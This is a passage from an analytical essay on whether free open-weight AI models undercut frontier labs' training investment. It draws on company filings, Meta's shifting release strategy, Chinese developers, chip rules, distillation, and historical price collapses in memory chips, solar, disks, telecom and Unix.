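Most of the spending in the first table may have little to do with building better models. Amazon, for example, expects to devote most of its $220 billion to its cloud business, which customers use for many purposes, including inference on open models. Joshua Achiam's argument implies that such spending can rise while frontier training stagnates.

No large technology company publishes what it spends on training alone, but Anthropic's IPO filing comes closest. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, while most went to research and development.

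Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). By Kahn's figures, the cost of serving customers rose by 135%, to $2.4 billion, so it must have been about $1 billion a year earlier. Subtracting that $1 billion from the 2025 total gives a rough upper limit on spending on research computing in that half.

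| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4 times |
| Everything else, mostly research | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion | 5 times |
| Total | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8 times |

Research computing therefore seems to have grown about twice as fast as inference. Anthropic has some freedom in how it splits its costs, but only a very large change in that split would turn a fivefold increase into a fall.

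This is the best available evidence on frontier training, and it counts against the idea that R1 deterred Anthropic from building better models. But it covers only one company, an unusually successful one, and ends just before K3 appeared. The higher bill for the third quarter is a poor guide to what happened next, because about half of it paid for expensive short-term capacity.

Even research spending doesn't directly measure spending on large training runs, which the slowdown argument is about, because those runs account for only a small part of it. A company that had lost faith in larger models could still increase its research spending by running more experiments aimed at cheaper ones.

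### Debt, and a slowdown that comes all at once

Until recently, the large technology companies paid for their data centers mainly out of profits, but they are finding this harder. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion. If they want to spend much more in 2027, they will probably have to borrow much of the money.

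The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside financing, mostly debt, covering about half. The Bank now expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the Bank estimates these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

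An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise to pay that does not appear among a company's debts. Meta, for example, is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data center projects and will rent the buildings when they are ready. Other investors supply the rest of the money and rely on the rent. Arrangements like this make it hard to tell who would lose money if AI earned less than expected.

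Lenders respond to bad news differently from shareholders. Suppose a data center company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest, so it owes $800 million a year in interest. It earns $1 billion a year in rent after running costs.

| Fall in rent | Yearly income | Left after interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 10% | $900 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $800 million | Nothing |
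| 30% | $700 million | $100 million short |

The company's lenders receive the same $800 million whether rents stay the same or fall by 20%, so they might not react to the first few price cuts. If rents fall by 30%, the company cannot pay its interest. Lenders who expect this will refuse to finance its next data center, and may also refuse similar companies that are still sound because they cannot tell which ones are.

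The possibility of AGI does not reassure lenders much either. A shareholder who thinks there is a 5% chance of an enormous payoff may tolerate years of poor results, but a lender receives only the agreed interest even if AGI arrives, so it cares mainly about what happens in the other 95% of cases.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. One example of circular financing is Google's investment in Anthropic, which is also a major customer of Google's cloud business. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose money on both the investment and the cloud business just when Anthropic most needed its help.

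The Bank thought these financing commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A strong open model could cause that, but so could a fall in demand or a disappointing frontier model, among other things. The slowdown argument only requires open models to reduce margins enough that the next piece of bad news does more damage, not to cause a crash on their own.

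CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, lost more than 30% of their value in October 2026, as investors compared spending on infrastructure with the revenue it was bringing in. In the week that Anthropic went public, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank found limited damage to other markets. Anthropic's share sale still went ahead, so investors were still willing to fund the most successful frontier company.

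Anthropic could also survive a long interruption in funding. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale added $79.4 billion. The total is three times what it owes for computing over the year to September 2027. If later payments are spread evenly, the money would cover its computing commitments until about the end of 2028, even if revenue covered only its other costs. Before the shares began trading, Ortutay wrote that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more, but that looks less likely after the sale.

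OpenAI has less protection than Google or Anthropic. 心怡 cites an internal forecast that OpenAI would use up about $218 billion of cash between 2026 and 2029. If investors and lenders withdrew in 2027, OpenAI might have to cut research within months, while Google would still have its advertising income and Anthropic its reserves.

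## Who pays for open models, and whether they will go on paying

Open models also cost money to train, so they will keep pushing down frontier companies' prices only if someone keeps paying for new ones. A free model loses most of its ability to compete once frontier models improve. Some of the money comes from companies that make their money from other businesses, such as advertising or chips. The rest comes from Chinese developers, most of which have no such business to fund them.

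### Commoditizing a complement

*Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky, explains why a company might pay for something it gives away. His general rule is that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," which are the things people buy along with those products. For example, when flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there, so hotels can charge more. A hotel owner would therefore like airlines to compete until fares are little more than the cost of running the flight.

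Suppose a business has $100 a month to spend on AI, of which $60 goes to the developer of a closed model and $40 to a supplier of computing power. If an equally good model becomes free, the business can spend all $100 on computing power, two and a half times as much as before. The supplier might therefore be willing to pay part of the cost of creating the free model.

Spolsky's best example is Microsoft. When it licensed an operating system to IBM for the first PC, it kept the right to sell the same system to other computer makers. Those makers competed until PCs were cheap and nearly identical, and almost everyone who bought one needed Microsoft's software.

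The strategy works only for a company that still has something scarce to sell. IBM also tried it, publishing its PC's design so that other companies would make cheap add-in parts, but rivals used the same documents to copy the whole computer. In Spolsky's view, Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, made a similar mistake. It paid for free software but also promoted the Java programming language, which let programs run on anyone's hardware.

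Spolsky also warns against seeing a clever plan behind every free product. Netscape released its web browser's code, supposedly to help sell its server software, but he thinks its managers probably just went along with what the programmers wanted.

### Meta's case for giving models away

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spent more on open models than almost any other company. It offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. Llama 2 followed that July and was free for commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters.

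Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* with that release. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and said he did not want to depend on a competitor in the same way for AI. He also expected outsiders to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. He thought competition was so fast that publishing one model would not give away a lasting advantage.

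According to the letter, selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue or its ability to pay for research, as it would for a closed developer. The slowdown argument applies poorly to Meta because free models can destroy the profit from selling AI without reducing the profit that pays for Meta's research.

Zuckerberg had mentioned another benefit that April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Meta expected to spend so much on AI that if outsiders found ways to run its models 10% more efficiently, it could save billions of dollars. At Meta's current rate of capital expenditure, even a 1% saving would be worth about $1.4 billion a year.

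### From Llama to Muse

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Meta had trained the model on the answers to benchmark questions. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its own chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

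Wang's team produced Muse Spark in April 2026, and Meta kept the weights private. Only selected partners could use the model through their own software, which made it more restricted than the models that rivals sold to anyone (Fortune, 2026). This worried developers who had built products on Llama. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Meta already planned a version under an open license, so the company never turned completely to closed models.

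In August, three and a half weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on laptops, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune (2026)). He also asked the US government to support the effort.

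In October, Meta settled on a mixture of open and closed models. On October 12 it launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in Meta (2026), the company's third-quarter results. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary. Three days after launching Wonder, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. By then it also had a newer, closed version of Spark.

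The table shows these steps alongside Meta's capital expenditure. The 2024 and 2025 figures and the January forecast come from Meta's annual results (Meta, 2026). The later forecasts come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

| Date | What Meta did with its models | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1 | $39.2 billion in 2024 |
| April 2025 | Published Llama 4 | $72.2 billion in 2025 |
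| April 2026 | Kept Muse Spark closed | $115–135 billion forecast for 2026 (made in January) |
| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer and promised more | $130–145 billion forecast for 2026 |
| October 2026 | Sold Muse Wonder, published Muse Spark Open | $135–145 billion forecast for 2026 |

Eight days after Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast for that year from $35 billion to $37 billion and said it expected significant growth in 2025 (Meta (2024)). Spending rose by 84% in 2025 and will rise by another 94% in 2026 if Meta hits the middle of its latest forecast. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so to meet that forecast it needs to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

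Meta's spending grew quickly both when it gave its best models away and when it kept them closed. Advertising funded this spending, bringing in $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion of revenue in 2025. A company funded this way can lower what its rivals charge for AI and raise its own investment in the same year.

Meta can undercut its competitors with closed models too. It priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, and Zuckerberg said other developers' pricing was "very extreme and has very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can use advertising revenue to subsidize training and running their models, which companies that depend on selling AI cannot do. If Meta stopped publishing weights, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face a rich competitor willing to sell cheaply.

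### Why Meta stopped giving away its best model

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument depended on Meta not selling access to AI, but Meta now sells it. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's servers or subscribe to Meta's programming tool, Muse Code (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Meta's personal assistant, Muse, handles tasks such as shopping and booking appointments. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks.

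Most people will pay nothing for Meta's assistant. 凤凰网's *Meta三季度营收646亿美元超预期，AI投资见效，发行无投票权股票1拆2* (2026) reports that Meta plans to earn money from transaction fees, business tools, and subscriptions for heavy users and people who want the most advanced models. Zuckerberg thinks Muse will become very profitable within a few years if computing keeps getting more efficient.

The more Meta earns from selling AI models, the less reason it has to give them away. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that free models would raise Meta's advertising profit by $2 billion a year, because businesses could make better ads and people would spend longer on its apps. If Meta earns only $1 billion a year from selling models, it should publish them even if it loses all of that. If it earns $10 billion, publishing its best model would cost it far more than it gained.

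Meta gives up less revenue by publishing an older model than a newer one, because fewer customers would have paid for it, and the older model may still take business from OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper products. Publishing it also uses none of Meta's scarce chips, because other companies can run Muse Spark Open on their own machines. Zuckerberg said a shortage of computing power was one reason Muse was not yet available worldwide. Fireworks, Together AI and several other hosts offered Muse Spark Open on the first day, and it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)).

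Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta attached some commercial conditions to the model's license, so many developers, but not all, can use it for free. Chen also lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places to download the model.

Meta's money is also limited. Its free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025, and was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A New Mexico judge has ordered the company to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, a ruling it plans to appeal. Meta is also creating non-voting shares, partly to raise money. Selling them would let Zuckerberg fund more AI without giving up control, but the buyers will want a return, which may make giving models away harder to defend.

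So Meta is only a limited counterexample to the claim that free models drive out investment. It kept investing because it had other income. Once it had a model good enough to sell at the frontier, it kept the weights to itself, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Chip and cloud companies

Nvidia fits Spolsky's rule better than Meta does, because anyone who runs a model needs chips and Nvidia sells most of them. It trains its own open models, called Nemotron, and publishes much of their training data.

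If a chip company sells $200 billion of chips a year at a 75% gross margin, each 1% rise in sales brings in $1.5 billion of gross profit, so it could afford to spend up to that much a year on open models that raised its sales by 1%. But the hypothetical $80 billion training run used earlier would have to raise the company's sales by more than half to pay for itself in a year. Nvidia could therefore plausibly fund models that trail the frontier over the long term, but it is a much less plausible funder of frontier models.

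Nvidia also has to be careful not to hurt its best customers. Frontier companies use huge numbers of its chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Nvidia's free models made Anthropic and OpenAI cancel more chip orders than hosts of open models added, Nvidia would sell fewer chips overall.

Microsoft and Amazon have a weaker reason to pay for open models, because a cloud company can rent out chips to run a model that another company trained. Suppose a new open model would cost $2 billion and raise profits at each of three cloud companies by $1 billion. The three would gain by funding it together, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for Meta or Moonshot to do it. A chip supplier that sells to all three avoids this problem.

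Amazon has paid to develop an open model. It published the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. Nvidia also has an incentive to support models like Ergo, which are cheap and useful but much less capable than the best.

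Microsoft and Amazon also own parts of frontier developers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. When a customer switches from Claude to an open model on Amazon's cloud, Amazon still collects rent for the chips, but its stake in Anthropic may lose value.

Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all signed the July 2026 letter in support of open-weight models, and each had good reasons to want those models to remain legal and plentiful. Microsoft can profit from open models as well as from its large stake in OpenAI. Meta wanted cheaper AI and freedom from its rivals' products. Andreessen Horowitz backs many startups that spend a large part of their investors' money on AI, though it has also invested in OpenAI. But signing a letter takes little effort, so the signatures are weak evidence that these companies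 would pay for the next open model if Chinese developers stopped.

### Can Chinese developers afford to continue?

The strongest open models have mostly come from China, where the developers are much poorer. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan (roughly $220 million) on research and development and took in about 190 million yuan of revenue, according to its share prospectus. The company raised around $560 million by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic raised about 140 times as much by selling new shares in November.

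Moonshot plans to list its shares too. At the end of 2025 its founder, Yang Zhilin, told employees that the company had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to go public. The change of plan suggests that Moonshot wants much more money for training, or that investors' enthusiasm for Kimi K3 made this a good time to raise it.

A stock market listing would let Moonshot train larger models, which could increase the pressure on frontier companies. But public shareholders are less likely than a founder to accept giving the product away forever. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already raised their prices, but other companies that host their models can undercut them. A developer that wants to keep its customers could publish its weights later, or publish only its second-best model, as Meta does.

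Even a short delay in publishing open models would help frontier companies. If open developers sold each new model for three months before publishing it, the hypothetical company with the $1 billion training run would collect another $900 million at full price, though it would still have to compete with the new model on quality.

A hedge fund backs DeepSeek, while Alibaba's cloud business earns money when customers run Qwen models on it. By Spolsky's reasoning, that should make Alibaba one of the most dependable funders. But it kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and retreated further from open releases before returning to them. Rival clouds can host an open Qwen model as easily as Alibaba can, so Alibaba has to weigh the extra customers an open release attracts against those it could have kept by staying closed.

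These developers could suddenly stop publishing their models. Each publishes by choice, and although releasing open models helps an unknown company find users, it may be a poor strategy once the company has millions of them. But prices would stay under pressure unless the developers all stopped at about the same time, because one strong open model is enough to limit what others can charge for similar work.

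### The chip rule of November 2026

Money is of little use to a Chinese developer that cannot get chips. Many Chinese developers have avoided American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which is legal because the chips never enter China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

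Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, but the estimate is plausible because the company had to turn away subscribers in July for lack of chips.

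In the earlier example, an open model that was four months behind at release and replaced after six months was seven months behind on average. If its replacement took a year, the average would rise to ten months, and the model would be 16 months behind by the end. A frontier company would have much more time to earn back its training costs, even though new open models were still only four months behind at release.

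Other developers would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases, although the rule also affects other Chinese developers. Officials may grant licenses, and Chinese chips may improve. If the rule works, it will probably increase the share of open models that come from American companies, which have more chips but also more reason to protect the prices of closed models.

### How distillation works in practice

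In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested how much a model can learn from a stronger one's answers. It trained two versions of an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. One version practiced on mathematics and programming problems for more than 10,000 training steps, learning from whether its answers were right, and then solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The other learned from examples produced by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model and solved 72.6%.

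A small developer can gain more by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, than by doing a good deal of its own research. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but someone has to build the stronger model first. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. If each answer had been 10,000 tokens long, the answers attributed to Moonshot would have cost about $850,000 at $25 per million output tokens, which is tiny compared with the cost of building Claude.

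Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but if this is right, MiniMax did not consider an older Claude a good substitute for the latest one and needed Anthropic to keep improving its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while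 two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several factors (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

Distillation is difficult to stop because a frontier company has to show its models' answers to paying customers, and a distiller can pose as one or buy access through a reseller. The company can ban suspicious accounts or hide its models' reasoning, but both measures inconvenience honest customers.

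### Followers slow down when the leader does

If open developers learn from frontier models, slower progress at the frontier also slows their own. How much it slows depends on how much of their progress they make without learning from frontier models.

Suppose the frontier advances by 10 points a year and two open developers are both six months, or 5 points, behind. One only copies, gaining 2 points a year for every point it is behind. The other gains 5 points a year from its own research, plus 1 for every point it is behind. Both advance by 10 points a year, so neither catches up. The table shows how far behind they end up if investors cut funding and the frontier slows.

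| Frontier's progress per year | Lag of the developer that only copies | Lag of the developer that also does research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 points | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 points | 6 months | 2 months |

Both developers slow down to the frontier's new pace. The one that copies stays six months behind, because it has less to copy. The one that does its own research gets much closer to the frontier, so a frontier company has even less time to earn back the cost of its next training run. Investors might then cut funding again, and each slowdown could lead to another.

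But research by open developers also limits how far the slowdown can go. If the frontier advanced by less than 5 points a year, the developer with its own research would overtake it and become the new frontier. The copier could never do this, and an industry of copiers would stop improving soon after the leaders did.

In this example, if measures against distillation halved the rate of copying while the frontier still advanced by 10 points a year, both developers would fall a full year behind. Frontier companies would then have twice as long to sell each model before a free one matched it, even without a ban on open weights.

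Real open developers do a lot of their own research. DeepSeek and Moonshot have introduced methods that other companies use, and Meta's open models come from the same work as its closed ones. The new chip rule would hurt this research more directly than copying, which needs fewer chips. If the rule cut the second developer's own progress from 5 points a year to 3, that developer would go from six months behind to more than eight months behind, which would ease the pressure on frontier companies. The developer would also be less able to keep advancing the technology if those companies slowed down.

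## What happened to research spending when other industries' prices collapsed

The table compares what makers of memory chips, solar panels, disk drives, telephone networks and servers spent on research in the years before and after prices in their industries collapsed. The figures come from the companies' annual accounts, mostly for financial years, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Company | Product | Years | Change in revenue | Change in research spending |
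|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Memory chips, then processors | 1984–1986 | −22% | +27% |
| Micron | Memory chips | 2022–2023 | −49% | 0% |
| LONGi | Solar panels | 2023–2024 | −36% | −35% |
| Seagate | Disk drives | 2002–2010 | +87% | +26% |
| Lucent | Telecom equipment | 2001–2003 | −60% | −58% |
| Cisco | Telecom equipment | 2001–2003 | −15% | −20% |
| Sun | Unix servers | 2001–2004 | −39% | −4% |

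In four of the seven cases, research spending moved in the same direction as revenue, by about as much or less. Intel, Micron and Sun kept spending on research while their sales fell, each for a different reason, and Sun did not survive.

### Memory chips

Memory chips and AI models both require a great deal of money for each generation before the first sale, and buyers of both treat rival products as interchangeable.

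In 1985 the price of common memory chips fell by roughly three-quarters in about a year. Demand for computers had slowed just as Japanese companies, which had benefited from a government research program in the 1970s, were opening new factories. Most American manufacturers stopped making these chips, including Intel, which had built its business on them. Intel lost $173 million in 1986 but spent more on research than ever, partly because IBM, which needed Intel's processors for its PCs, had invested about $250 million in the company a few years earlier.

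Intel also had a better product to spend the money on, the 386 processor, which it launched in October 1985. It had licensed its earlier processors to other manufacturers, but it kept the 386 almost entirely to itself, and AMD did not start selling a copy until 1991. Intel had replaced a product that its rivals could match with one that it could protect for more than five years. To do the same, a frontier AI company would need a product that open developers could not match within months, and its next model may not be one.

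Memory chips kept improving without Intel. By the end of the 1980s, Japanese companies were selling chips that held 64 times as much data as the standard chips of the early 1980s.

Later slumps drove more companies out of business. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, which left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with more than 90% of the market. When prices nearly halved again in 2023, Micron lost $5.8 billion but still spent $3.1 billion on research, the same as the year before. Instead, it cut spending on factories and equipment from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion, and its debt roughly doubled. By 2025 its gross margin had risen from −9% to about 40%.

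Lenders had good reason to keep lending to Micron during the slump, because memory prices had recovered many times before and a newcomer would have needed years and many billions of dollars to catch up. Frontier AI has not yet gone through a full cycle of price collapse and recovery.

### Solar panels and disk drives

The price of solar panels fell by about four-fifths between 2008 and 2012, mainly because Chinese manufacturers expanded quickly with cheap credit from state banks. Several companies went bankrupt, including Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells; Solyndra, an American startup with a $535 million federal loan guarantee; and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech. First Solar, an American manufacturer that survived, held its research spending almost steady, at $141 million in 2011 and $134 million in 2013.

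Solar panels kept getting better. A typical new one turned about 15% of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and more than 20% by the early 2020s. But manufacturers paid for only part of this progress. Researchers at the University of New South Wales used public money in the 1980s to develop one of the main improvements, a cell design that factories adopted on a large scale three decades later. German households also helped by paying extra for electricity so that solar farms could earn a guaranteed price.

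The price collapse did more damage to unproven technologies. Solyndra made tube-shaped panels without silicon, a plan that made sense only while silicon panels were expensive. Cheap standard panels spread faster and kept improving, while investors lost interest in alternatives. Cheap AI models could similarly make it harder to fund unusual approaches, even while the usual one kept advancing.

A second price collapse hit the successful Chinese manufacturers. Solar panel prices in China fell by about 60% in 2023 and 2024, and LONGi, one of the largest manufacturers, cut its research spending from 7.7 billion yuan to 5.0 billion (about $700 million). It still set a world record for cell efficiency in 2024. The research behind a record often begins years earlier, so a cut may take a long time to affect the technology.

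Disk drives are the best example for people who expect greater use of AI to make up for lower prices. A gigabyte of disk space cost about $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010, but people stored so much more data that Seagate's revenue nearly doubled between 2002 and 2010. Its research spending rose too, though part of both increases came from buying a rival, Maxtor. The number of disk drive manufacturers fell from 13 in 1996 to three by the mid-2010s.

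Seagate's research spending peaked at about $1.35 billion in 2015 and fell to $724 million by 2025, even though its gross margin rose from about 14% in 2009 to 35% in 2025. Less competition and higher margins did not lead to more research, probably because faster flash memory had taken over much of the market and Seagate had less to gain from better disks.

Higher research spending did not always bring faster progress, either. The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk roughly doubled every year around 2000, but grew by only about 10% to 20% a year for much of the 2010s, even though Seagate was spending more on research. Engineers were running into physical limits. If frontier AI slows down, people could just as easily blame lower investment for a problem that more money could not have solved.

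### Telecom equipment after 2001

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. The price of carrying data collapsed, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the surviving companies stopped ordering equipment.

Lucent, which had inherited Bell Labs from AT&T, cut its research spending from $3.5 billion in 2001 to $1.5 billion in 2003. Nortel of Canada roughly halved its research spending between 2000 and 2003 and went bankrupt in 2009. Cisco, which had plenty of cash, cut its research spending by only a fifth. Lucent had lent its customers money to buy its equipment, so when those customers failed, it lost both the sales and the loans. The Bank of England now sees the same danger in AI's circular financing.

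Fiber optics is the clearest case of a price collapse that held a technology back. Around 2000 the best commercial systems sent 10 gigabits a second over each color of light in a fiber. Operators did not widely adopt 100-gigabit systems until after 2010. Some of that delay came from technical difficulty, but customers also had little reason to pay for faster equipment when so much fiber was unused.

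Some of the research moved to China. Huawei kept investing through the slump, and in 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to lend up to $10 billion to Huawei and its foreign customers. By the 2010s, Huawei was one of the leading suppliers of mobile networks. Total research spending on telecom equipment therefore fell less steeply than research spending at Lucent and Nortel.

Neither copying nor free products caused this crash. The comparison with AI holds only if the companies building data centers have overestimated demand. If they have, frontier research could suffer badly even without open models.

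### Unix, which had a free rival

Of the five products, only Unix faced a competitor that anyone could download for free. Sun Microsystems sold expensive servers that ran Solaris, its version of Unix. From the late 1990s, customers could run Linux on cheap servers with Intel chips instead. The dot-com crash put many of Sun's best customers out of business at the same time, so Linux caused only part of the damage to Sun.

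Sun's revenue fell from $18.3 billion in 2001 to $11.2 billion in 2004, but its research spending barely changed. It had billions in the bank, and in 2004 Microsoft paid it nearly $2 billion, about a year of Sun's research spending, to settle legal disputes and license its technology. The research produced software that engineers still admire, including a new file system and a tool for finding faults in running systems. In 2005 Sun began publishing the source code of its Solaris operating system, but it never recovered its old customers, and Oracle bought it in 2010.

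A company can therefore keep up its research for most of a decade after a free rival has ruined its business. But Sun was drawing on savings from its good years. A frontier company that depends on new investment would probably have to stop much sooner.

Operating systems kept improving because other companies paid to develop Linux. IBM promised to spend $1 billion on it in 2001, and by 2018 Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, was spending almost $600 million a year on research. Each company could pay for the parts it needed, which is much harder to do with a large training run.

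### What Chinese imports did to American research

Case histories cannot show what a company would have spent on research if prices had held up. Economists have tried to find out by comparing companies that faced different amounts of new competition from Chinese imports.

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched US patents to the listed companies that owned them and compared changes from 1991 to 1999 and from 1999 to 2007. It measured how much Chinese imports grew in each industry as a share of the American market.

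Chinese imports might have risen in some industries because the American companies in those industries were already in trouble. To account for this, the study used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict their growth in the United States. If China sold more furniture in all of these countries, the cause was probably in China rather than in the American furniture industry.

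For each percentage point of the market that Chinese imports gained, companies' research spending fell by about 0.95% and their patents by about 1.35%, compared with less exposed companies. Imports gained 4.5 points in an average period, which implies about 4% less research spending and 6% fewer patents. Research spending at these companies was growing by around 50% a period, so it still rose, but slightly more slowly.

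Worldwide sales fell by about 0.8% for each point, nearly as much as research did, so on average companies cut research roughly in line with their sales. Patents fell by 2.4% per point at companies with little capital per worker, but were almost unaffected at those with more. Patents by universities and government bodies did not decline, which suggests that the drop at companies was not simply due to a lack of new ideas in these fields.

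Results were similar after the United States decided in 2000 to make its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and after quotas on textiles and clothing were removed.

### Why a European study found the opposite

In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied companies in 12 European countries and found that Chinese competition increased innovation. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, companies in that industry applied for about 3.2% more patents. They also spent more on research and bought more computers, although their prices and profits fell. Companies with little technology tended to shrink or close.

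One possible explanation is that competition reduces the profit a company gives up when it innovates. If a factory can no longer sell its old product at a good price, it loses less by moving engineers and machines to a new product. Likewise, when inference prices fall, a frontier company loses less by moving chips from inference to training, although in the earlier example the reward for training fell by even more.

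The patent result has not held up well. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, reanalyzed the same data and found several coding errors in an important check. They also objected to the European study's use of a common shortcut, adding one to every company's patent count. The study did this because many companies had no patents in a given year, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. The shortcut made a large difference in textiles.

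| Average patents per textile company | 2000 | 2005 | Fall | Fall after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed to China | 0.72 | 0.042 | 94% | 39% |
| Less exposed to China | 1.97 | 0.11 | 94% | 63% |

Patents fell by 94% among both the exposed companies and the others, mostly because the patent office had not yet processed many recent applications. Adding one to each patent count makes the exposed companies look much more inventive than the others, only because they started with fewer patents. When Campbell and Mau corrected the errors, they found either no significant effect or a negative one, depending on the controls.

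Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. The others include higher productivity, more use of computers, and a shift of jobs towards companies with better technology. That is a fair defense of the paper as a whole, but the disputed result is the one that conflicts with the American study.

There may also be real differences between the two continents. Autor and colleagues note that the gap between the best and worst companies in an industry tends to be wider in the United States. According to the inverted-U theory described earlier, competition discourages companies that are far behind, so it should do more harm there. A difference in the size of the shock is a less likely reason, because Campbell and Mau (2019) show in their longer analysis, *Trade Induced Technological Change*, that Chinese imports grew by similar amounts in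 both places relative to the size of the economy.

*Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) offers a better explanation. It separates French companies whose products competed with Chinese goods from those that used such goods as materials. Both kinds can belong to the same industry. In clothing, for example, some companies made women's jackets, while others bought women's trousers and embroidered them. China's share of imports rose by 30 percentage points for the jackets and 22 for the trousers. The jacket makers' sales fell sharply, while the embroiderers' sales grew.

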